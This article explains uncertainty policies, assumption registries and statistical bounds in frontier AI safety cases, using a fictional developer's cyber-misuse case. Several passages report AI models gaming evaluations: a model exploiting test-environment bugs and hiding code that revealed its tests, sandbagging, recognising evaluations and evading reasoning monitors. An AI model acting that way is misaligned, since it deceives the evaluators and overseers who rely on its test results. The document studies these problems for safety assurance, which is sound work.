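# Uncertainty policies and assumption registries in AI safety cases

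## What a safety case is and where its uncertainty lies

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt the older method of checking designs against fixed rules. Researchers and companies have since tried to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The developer argues that it is acceptable to train, use or release a particular model, a reviewer looks for flaws in the argument, and decision-makers read the result.

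Every such argument has gaps. Tests cover only a small part of what users will ask of a model, safeguards may fail in ways nobody tried, and some steps rest on statements that its writers cannot prove. An uncertainty policy is a set of rules, fixed in advance, for stating these gaps in a safety case and acting on them. An assumption registry is a maintained list of the unproven statements and outside conditions that the argument needs. Each entry records the claims it supports, its evidence, its owner and the conditions for reviewing it.

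### Claim, argument and evidence

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a British defence standard, under which the case must hold "for a given application in a given environment". Its staff have put the contents more plainly. A developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that connects them, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*

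The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Suppose a model fails 95 of 100 hacking exercises. Whether this evidence shows that the model is safe to release depends on how hard the exercises were, how closely they resemble real attacks and how much help the testers gave the model. An author who writes out the argument has to answer each of these questions, and a reviewer can then disagree with the answers.

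Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case for frontier AI into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Scope covers the system, its safeguards and who can reach it. They presume the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. In their worked sketch, risk becomes unacceptable when the system's yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The evidence consists of capability tests, expert consultation, reports from red teams (people hired to attack the system) and a forecast of how later improvements might raise the model's abilities. They offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim this evidence would suffice. It is hard to see how such evidence could establish so small a probability, and much of the uncertainty in an AI safety case comes from this gap between the objective and the available tests.

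### A running example

Northgate, a fictional developer, wants to release a model through an online interface open to anyone with a free account. All figures in the example are invented. Northgate's safety case has one main claim, G1, and three supporting claims.

| Label | Claim | Evidence Northgate offers |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Releasing the model does not create unacceptable cyber-misuse risk | G2, G3 and G4 together |
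| G2 | The model is below the company's cyber capability threshold | Scores on hacking tasks and a report from outside experts |
| G3 | The safeguards refuse harmful requests | Refusal tests and attempts to trick the model into complying |
| G4 | Monitoring catches what the safeguards miss | The share of planted misuse attempts that the monitor flags |

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. Northgate takes its threshold from the middle of three cyber tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. A model reaches that tier when it substantially increases small organisations' cyber capabilities, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

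Northgate includes G3 and G4 because it might be wrong about what the model can do. If it were certain of G2, and certain that a model below the threshold could do no serious harm, it would have little need for them. The table does not show how much the safety case relies on each layer.

### How the notation marks what nobody has proved

Safety engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. The most relevant convention here is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body, maintains the current definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

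In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and appears in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which is the reasoning that leads from lower claims to a higher one. A circle holds a "solution", which is a reference to a piece of evidence. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run from a claim to the conditions under which the author states it. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond under a claim marks an argument the author has deliberately left undeveloped.

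An assumption appears as an oval with the letter A beside it, and SCSC defines it as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument below it, whereas a justification, an oval marked J, applies only to the element it is attached to. Diagrams stay readable because nobody has to restate the assumption, but an engineer checking a test result six levels down may be relying on an assumption near the top of another page.

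When several claims support a higher one, GSN treats them as an indivisible combination, and when an author gives two lines of argument for the same claim, GSN requires both. Northgate's diagram would therefore look the same whether its argument needs all of G2, G3 and G4 or would still hold without one of them. The company would have to state which is true in the text of the strategy.

### Assumption, context, dependency, defeater

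A claim's context specifies the situation the claim applies to. Part of G1's context is that users access the model through Northgate's servers and cannot download it. If Northgate later published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), G1 might still be true of the original release, but it would no longer describe the situation that mattered.

An assumption can be false even when the setting is exactly as described. G2 depends on the assumption that outside attackers cannot get much more out of the model than Northgate's own testers did. Northgate cannot prove this before release, and an outsider's blog post could show it to be false a month later.

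A dependency is something outside a claim that must hold for the claim to hold. Suppose Northgate's monitor relies on another firm's classifier, a program that sorts traffic into harmless and suspect. G4 then depends on that classifier, which the supplier can change on its own schedule while the safety case stays the same. In its guidance on complex military systems, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests an assumption as one way to record the interaction between two systems. That works on a diagram, but a registry works better if it lists the thing relied on (the classifier) separately from the assumption about it (that it still catches what it caught in testing), because different people will need to monitor them.

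A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument might be wrong. One defeater for G2 is that Northgate's testers gave the model an hour for each hacking task, and it might complete some tasks if given a day. In the 2021 edition of GSN, SCSC added a way to draw such challenges, as a dashed arrow from the challenge to its target, with a cross over the target if the challenge succeeds. Authors can also challenge a challenge. Any remaining doubt stays visible as residual doubt, and decision-makers then choose whether to accept it.

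A defeater's arrow should point to the part of the argument that is at fault. SCSC warns that people readily attack a piece of evidence that is valid in itself when the fault lies in how it is used. Northgate's scores may be accurate for one-hour attempts. The defeater applies to the inference from "failed within an hour" to "is below the threshold", so crossing out the scores would discard good data and leave the bad inference in place.

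These distinctions are less clear in practice. Buhl and colleagues put assumptions under scope, next to the system description. When SCSC maps GSN onto a standard data model for assurance arguments, it turns an assumption into a claim with the status "assumed" and gives context a separate type. Yet its 2021 standard describes a statement of context as making an assertion. A larger problem is that authors often write down neither context nor assumptions, and nobody can monitor an unwritten assumption once the engineers who knew it have left. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which proposes GSN as a tool for managing change, describes many existing safety cases as treating context as assumed knowledge and leaving assumptions implicit.

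### Chance, ignorance and the missing entry

Northgate's model succeeds in 4 of 200 attempts at a hacking task, or 2%. Repeating the 200 attempts might produce 2 successes, or 7. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and more data reduces its effect on the estimate. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a success rate p over n attempts is √(p(1−p)/n). That is about one percentage point here, and would be about a tenth of a point with 20,000 attempts.

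Suppose that a better set of tools would raise the success rate to 30%. Northgate could repeat its original test a million times without discovering this. The uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and only a different investigation can reduce it. A narrow statistical interval in a safety case accounts for chance but may leave out this larger uncertainty. OpenAI partly allows for it by treating the capability found in one round of testing as a lower bound, because prompting methods and supporting software keep improving.

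Lack of knowledge is also the bigger worry in AI generally. AISI wrote in 2024 that frontier AI involves more uncertainty than the industries that already use safety cases, because it lacks established theory and practice, and anyone writing a safety case would have to assume the results of experiments nobody had yet run.

Some of this ignorance consists of known unknowns, which Northgate can write down, assign to an owner and decide how to handle while the answers are missing. For example, Buhl and colleagues at AISI ask whether a model could deliberately underperform when it detects a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and how far anyone can rely on capability tests at all.

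It cannot do the same for a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of. In principle, GSN can record this as an assumption, and the example SCSC uses to introduce assumptions is "All credible hazards have been identified". In Northgate's diagram, that would be one oval attached near the top, and it would apply to everything beneath it. Testing the listed hazards cannot confirm this assumption, because it is about whether the list is complete.

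### Who writes these documents, and under what rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish material of this kind, though they mostly call it a risk report, system card, model card or model report. AISI noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind had already written "safety case with red team validation" into one of its mitigation levels, and that Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for more capable models. However, Buhl and colleagues at AISI said that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

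These reports accompany safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for every frontier model a developer makes. A safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues stress that it must show not only that the developer followed its own policy but also why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable. If Northgate shows that its model is below the threshold, it must still explain why it set the threshold there.

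In Europe the main text is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which is binding law. Other companies have to show this by other means. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only providers of models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Signatories agree, among other things, to keep safety margins, to state the conditions that would invalidate their justification for a release, and to keep their reports up to date.

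OpenAI's framework of May 2026 is both the public summary of the safety and security framework that the Code requires and the company's frontier AI framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It overlaps with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company still uses for its own approach to the most serious risks. For each covered model, OpenAI records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details in system cards or similar documents. It also commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold".

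That commitment comes close to a list of assumptions, but the framework prescribes no format for one. AI has no standard assumption registry. Thresholds appear in the frameworks, test results in the system cards, and justifications in model reports that the public may not see in full. Explicit assumptions appear mostly in researchers' sketches. Readers have to combine all of these sources to find out what a given release decision is based on.

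### The objection from York

Some safety engineers think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, where GSN was developed, argue this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They point out that advocates of AI safety cases justify the idea by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If the AI field doesn't also adopt the techniques used in those industries, that record is no longer a reason to use safety cases.

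Their main complaint is that much of the AI work makes the safety case for a finished model just before deployment, whereas in established practice a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. Northgate's case is open to this criticism because all three of its supporting claims concern the finished product, and none records a decision made in training, such as leaving certain attack code out of the data.

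Feakins and colleagues also object to how some of the arguments are built. In one published template for cyber risk, a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. GSN allows a claim to connect straight to evidence, so the template doesn't break the notation's rules, but the objection to its reasoning is right. "No risk" is far too broad a conclusion for a test score alone to support, and writing out the missing steps would have exposed an assumption about attackers' skill or testers' effort.

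Instead, they want a routine that safety engineers already know: identify the hazards, remove or reduce them, document what remains, and have a named risk owner decide whether to accept it. A hazard log records all of this. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same university, argued for assuring the whole system.

None of the researchers under criticism appears to have published a reply, but their existing work partly answers the criticism. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some safety cases start before development and are updated throughout a system's life. The York authors acknowledge this passage but find it brief. The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because aerospace engineers can usually say which design choice prevents which failure, while AI developers often cannot. AI developers therefore have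 to rely more on tests of the finished model than is desirable.

The criticism seems strongest on record-keeping. A log with named owners needs no new science, and Northgate could start one now. The criticism is weaker on measurement. Feakins and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier AI. Their example of handling leftover risk from chemical and biological knowledge moves from the training data through two safety techniques in turn and ends with an owner accepting a side effect, but it never estimates how much of the original danger is left.

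## Uncertainty bounds on test results

Northgate's evidence for G3, the claim that its safeguards refuse harmful requests, includes a test in which testers made 3,000 attempts to get forbidden help with hacking. The safeguards stopped every attempt. This result supports an upper limit on the failure rate, not a failure rate of zero, because safeguards that fail once in 10,000 harmful requests would pass the same test about three times in four.

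### The bound from a clean test

Let p be the unknown probability that the safeguards fail on one harmful request. If the attempts are independent and p is the same for each, the chance that all n attempts pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance shrinks as p grows. At some value of p a clean result would be so lucky that it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

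Any higher failure rate would make the clean result even less likely, so Northgate rejects those rates and keeps the rest. The highest value of p it keeps is the upper bound at 95% confidence. With 3,000 attempts, this bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. For large n, 3/n gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Northgate's test found no failures, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million harmful requests. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the company would need about three million attempts without a failure.

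The 95% means that if many developers computed bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. People often misread it as a 95% probability that Northgate's own rate is below 0.1%. That probability depends on a prior, meaning a view of p held before the test. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the 95% upper bound would be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/(n+1)</sup>, which is practically the same here. Both bounds account only for chance variation in sampling, not for doubt about the argument that uses them.

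Published bounds can differ because some are one-sided and others are two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form of the same method, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. With this form, Northgate's upper bound would be 1 − 0.025<sup>1/3000</sup>, or 0.12%. A safety case should state which form it uses.

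It should also state how many attempts testers planned and what they did after a failure. Suppose attempt 1,700 had got through, and Northgate's engineers had fixed the fault and run the same 3,000 prompts again. Even if no attempt got through on the second run, the formula would not apply, because it requires prompts the engineers have not already seen.

### Attacks that resemble each other

The bound depends most on the assumption that the test results are independent. Northgate's testers produced their 3,000 attacks by writing 100 variants of each of 30 families, such as role-play or requests hidden in computer code. If the safeguards recognise one role-play attack, they'll probably recognise the next.

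Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation. At 0, two attempts from the same family are no more alike in outcome than two from different families, and at 1, every variant in a family has the same outcome. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per family and ρ is the correlation. With 100 variants per family and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so 3,000 attempts carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. Putting 59 into the formula raises the bound from 0.1% to about 5%.

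| Correlation within a family | Effective number of attempts | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed per million harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% | 10,800 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% | 49,200 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

These corrected figures are approximate because the divisor describes how clustering widens the spread of an average, which doesn't translate exactly into the chance of seeing no failures. Northgate also can't estimate the correlation from its own test, since 3,000 identical results contain no variation. It has to assume a value based on earlier models or on attacks that did succeed, and this assumption has a fifty-fold effect on the bound.

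More variants per family would hardly help, since even 1,000 would raise the effective number of attempts only from 59 to 60. Spreading the original 3,000 attempts over 300 families of 10 would raise it to 545 and lower the bound to about 0.5%. Even then, the bound would apply only to families like the ones the testers thought of.

Clustering on this scale occurs in ordinary AI benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted error was 3.05 times the naive one. Information is inversely proportional to the square of that ratio, so the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages and 1.10 for another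 reading test. The adjustment is worth computing for each test because its size can't be guessed from the number of questions.

### Error bars on small tests

Evaluations that report an error bar usually use the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends it but notes that it needs many questions.

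Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that when every result is the same, the standard error is zero and the error bar has no width. An error bar calculated this way would present Northgate's clean test result as certain. Miller's adjustment for clusters also gives zero. For less extreme cases, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals adjusted for clusters also contained the true rate less often than labelled when there was little data.

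In Northgate's hacking task, the model succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts. The shortcut gives a one-sided upper limit of 3.6% on the success rate, while the exact calculation, known as Clopper-Pearson, gives 4.5%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The extra width seems worth accepting in a safety case because it makes the upper limit more cautious.

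Some current tests are much smaller. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had ten working days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. If a model failed five independent pass-or-fail tasks, the upper bound on its success rate would be 45%. METR didn't use its tasks to estimate a rate, and called the evaluation preliminary. With so few tasks, any conclusion has to depend mostly on the reasoning around the results.

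According to *evalci* (2026), a software library that packages these methods, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but only up to a limit. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

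### Floors and ceilings

The bound on safeguard failures is an upper limit, which is what G3 needs. G2, the claim that the model is below Northgate's cyber threshold, also needs an upper limit, on what the model can do, but a capability test doesn't provide one. Testers learn that the model can do the tasks it completes, but for the rest they learn only that it failed with their prompts and tools in the time they allowed.

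The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training. Because of this gap, a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software through which it receives a task and acts on it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzles set in unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% with a harness that rival developers can't use. Repeating the test with the neutral harness would not have revealed the higher score. The gap could be smaller or larger on a hacking test.

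OpenAI's governance framework treats such results as lower bounds, but it also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A low score can do that only if the testers came close to the model's best performance, or if the safety margin between the score and the threshold is large enough to cover what they missed.

Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks exaggerate the length of research task a model can handle in practice. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness. But it should reassure Northgate only a little, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model, and it is often clear whether an attempt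 to break into a computer has succeeded.

Whether a bound is upper or lower matters for safeguards too. Nazeri and colleagues' method steers a model towards harmful responses to a fixed prompt and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. Any harmful response it misses could only increase the total, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm, without the usual 5% allowance for an unlucky sample. Such a bound can refute a claim like G3 but can't support one, however small the bound is.

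### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but cheating made this difficult. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade (METR, 2026). In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

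The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years because discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

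Counting cheating as failure is cautious if the aim is to avoid exaggerating AI progress, but a safety claim needs to avoid underestimating the model. If Northgate had to argue that a model's horizon was below some limit, the cautious choice would be to count the cheating attempts as successes, which gives a horizon of over 270 hours. That may well be too high, since finding a flaw in a test is different from doing the task, although in a cyber evaluation finding flaws is close to the ability being measured. The 270-hour figure is also outside the suite's reliable range, so the cautious scoring gives no usable upper bound.

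METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, but the upper bound on the model's capabilities then comes from the trend and the developer's figures, and a safety case would have to list both as dependencies.

Even when an interval is undisputed, a safety case should use the end that is less favorable to its claim. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A claim that the model is weak should still hold if the true value is 350 minutes. Arguably it should hold at even higher values, because the measure is based on a 50% success rate, and an attacker who can easily retry may need only one success in twenty attempts.

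METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Its title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Tests with longer tasks can find higher limits on a model's capabilities, but they don't settle how to score a model that cheats.

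### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Asking the same question many times can greatly help to expose rare failures, though it does little to improve the estimate of an average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when only its most likely response was counted, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when 10,000 responses were sampled for each request. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

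An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. At this scale, if it wrongly flagged just one response in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than that, unless the rate varies with the model being judged. Northgate's 3,000 attempts, with one response to each, would have missed most failures of this kind.

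Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely it is in the original model. A response that is 1,000 times likelier in the altered model counts as a thousandth of a response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

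*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting failures among untested prompts. For each prompt in a small test, the researchers measure the probability p that it triggers the unwanted behaviour and convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the one-in-100,000 prompt that a larger deployment would contain.

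The tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with between 100 and 1,000 prompts used to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts were off by far more. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

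A safety case could use such a forecast to decide what to investigate next. The forecast extends further beyond the test than the clean-test bound does, but it is a weaker limit on risk. One forecast in three was too low, and the method does not yet give an uncertainty interval. It also assumes that the straight line continues past the data, which the experiments checked only up to deployments a thousand times larger than the test. Northgate might receive millions of harmful requests, which could put it outside that range.

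Red-teamers who search for the worst prompts may find failures that random sampling would miss, but they can't say how often users would encounter them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tries to estimate the probability of such failures by fixing a reference distribution of prompts and searching for rare cases within it, without access to the model's internals. The method induced severely excessive resource use in ten open models and two frontier models, and estimated its probability. But the estimate depends on the chosen distribution, which may differ greatly from the requests that attackers send.

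### What no interval covers

All of these calculations treat harmful requests as draws from a fixed pool, but attackers reuse prompts that work and may publish them. A failure rate of 0.1% across all attacks can then become nearly 100% for the attack that everybody copies. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. Northgate can shorten the period in which a published attack works by patching quickly, but it needs separate evidence of its response time.

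Ordinary use also changes as customers write in other languages, connect new tools and find purposes the testers never considered. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release. This helps at the start, but they acknowledge that a trial does not account for changes over time.

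The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. More testing then narrows the interval around the wrong quantity, the model's behaviour when it detects a test. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This check may be becoming less useful. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

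METR also saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the matter, which would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

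## Confidence in the whole argument

Northgate's upper bound of 0.1% on safeguard failures assumes that the testers' prompts resemble the ones attackers will send, and that whoever marks the answers notices every failure. A reviewer who finds no mistake in the arithmetic may still doubt either assumption, and even a small doubt can matter more than the measured failure rate.

### What doubt does to a failure rate

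British nuclear engineers met this problem in the early 1990s, during the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. Its protection software was originally required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, which are occasions when the system has to act. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the new figure. At one stage, people seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true.

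Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, and will say nothing more. The chance that the next demand fails is the average failure rate over everything the expert thinks possible. To find the worst average, put the failure rate as high as the expert's statement allows. The share 1 − x then sits at y, and the remaining share x sits at 1, a system that always fails:

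y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

If a reviewer is 99% confident that Northgate's failure rate is below 0.1%, then x is 0.01, y is 0.001 and the worst-case expected failure rate is about 1.1%. At that rate, the expected number of failures per million harmful requests is about 11,000 instead of 1,000. This average combines a 99% chance of about 1,000 failures with a 1% chance that all million requests get through.

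More testing would barely lower the worst case. If Northgate tested enough to cut y from 0.1% to 0.001%, the worst case would still be 1.001%. Leaving y at 0.1% and lowering the doubt from 1% to 0.1% would bring it down to 0.2%. For the Sizewell reasoning to work, an expert would have needed 99.91% confidence in the one-in-10,000 claim.

Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful on its own. It is pessimistic for Northgate, because it allows for safeguards that always fail, and such safeguards could not have stopped 3,000 attacks in testing. More realistically, the testers may have missed a common kind of attack. If the safeguards would then fail 30% of the time, the average failure rate is 0.4%, still four times the figure from the test.

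### Adding a record of success

Conservative Bayesian inference extends the bound to include experience. The expert again states a single belief, that the failure rate is below y with confidence 1 − x, and the system then handles n demands without a failure. Bayes' rule reduces the weight of each possible failure rate according to how unlikely it makes that record. A system that always fails could not survive even one demand, so the worst case is no longer a failure rate of 1. It is some lower rate z, high enough to do damage but low enough to have plausibly escaped notice. The chance that the next demand fails is then at most

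[y(1 − y)<sup>n</sup>(1 − x) + z(1 − z)<sup>n</sup>x] / [(1 − y)<sup>n</sup>(1 − x) + (1 − z)<sup>n</sup>x]

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. Bishop and colleagues calculated it for an expert who believes that the failure rate is below 0.05%.

| Demands without failure | Worst case if the expert was 90% confident | Worst case if the expert was 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
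| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The early gains are large, but the worst case never falls below the original 0.05%, because the calculation treats everything the expert believes to be below 0.05% as exactly 0.05%. The limit disappears if the expert gives some probability to the software having no faults. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues pursue this idea for software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", which nobody could seriously claim of a large language model's safeguards.

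The table also assumes that the demands are typical of real use and that someone recognises every failure. A reactor's protection system comes closer to meeting these conditions than Northgate does. When an attacker gets past the safeguards without setting off the monitor, Northgate's records show an ordinary conversation, so the company would count the failure as a success.

### How Assurance 2.0 judges a case

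Few claims in an AI safety case come with a failure rate, so reviewers need some way to judge the rest of the argument. Assurance 2.0 is a general method for doing this, and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes it in detail.

The author first makes the argument logically sound. Wherever possible, each step should be deductive, so that the higher claim must be true if the claims below it are. This usually requires a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step works. Northgate, for example, would need a side-claim that any model above the threshold would have passed some of its hacking tasks before it could conclude from "the model failed our hacking tasks" that "the model is below the threshold". Writing the side-claim down gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

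Reviewers then judge how much the evidence contributes. One measure, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model below Northgate's threshold would get a low score 95% of the time, and a model above it would do so 60% of the time because the testers failed to bring out its abilities. The ratio for a low score is about 1.6. A reviewer who was 90% sure of G2 before the test should be 93% sure after a low score, so nearly all of the reviewer's final confidence comes from what they believed before the test.

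Next, people look for defeaters. The author must answer each one, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt. In their later work, Bloomfield and Rushby accept a residual doubt only if its risk is below a set limit, and they also count small doubts of the same kind. Ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be tolerable when 100 would not be. The aim is to examine the case so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. The method allows people to calculate a probability that the main claim is true only after the case meets this standard.

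### A trial on cyber misuse

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyber misuse. They started from a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. One claim in the template is that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which is the kind of sweeping statement Feakins and colleagues objected to.

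They expanded this part of the template and studied a fragment in which the developer claims it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer shuts the model down within one more day. The fragment also includes a side-claim that there is no delay between these stages, and each stage has its own side-claim about its evidence.

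One illustrative calculation assumes 60% confidence in detection given its evidence, 90% in revision and 80% in shutdown, with 70% to 90% for each of the four side-claims. Multiplying all seven figures gives 17% confidence in the whole argument. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (100% minus each confidence figure), which is valid even if the claims depend on one another. Here the doubts total 150%, so this method can't guarantee any confidence in the argument.

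To reach 95% for the fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements. By the same arithmetic, a safety case with 70 elements would need 99.93% in each. The 17% is not evidence about any real model because its inputs were invented, but the required confidence levels don't depend on those inputs.

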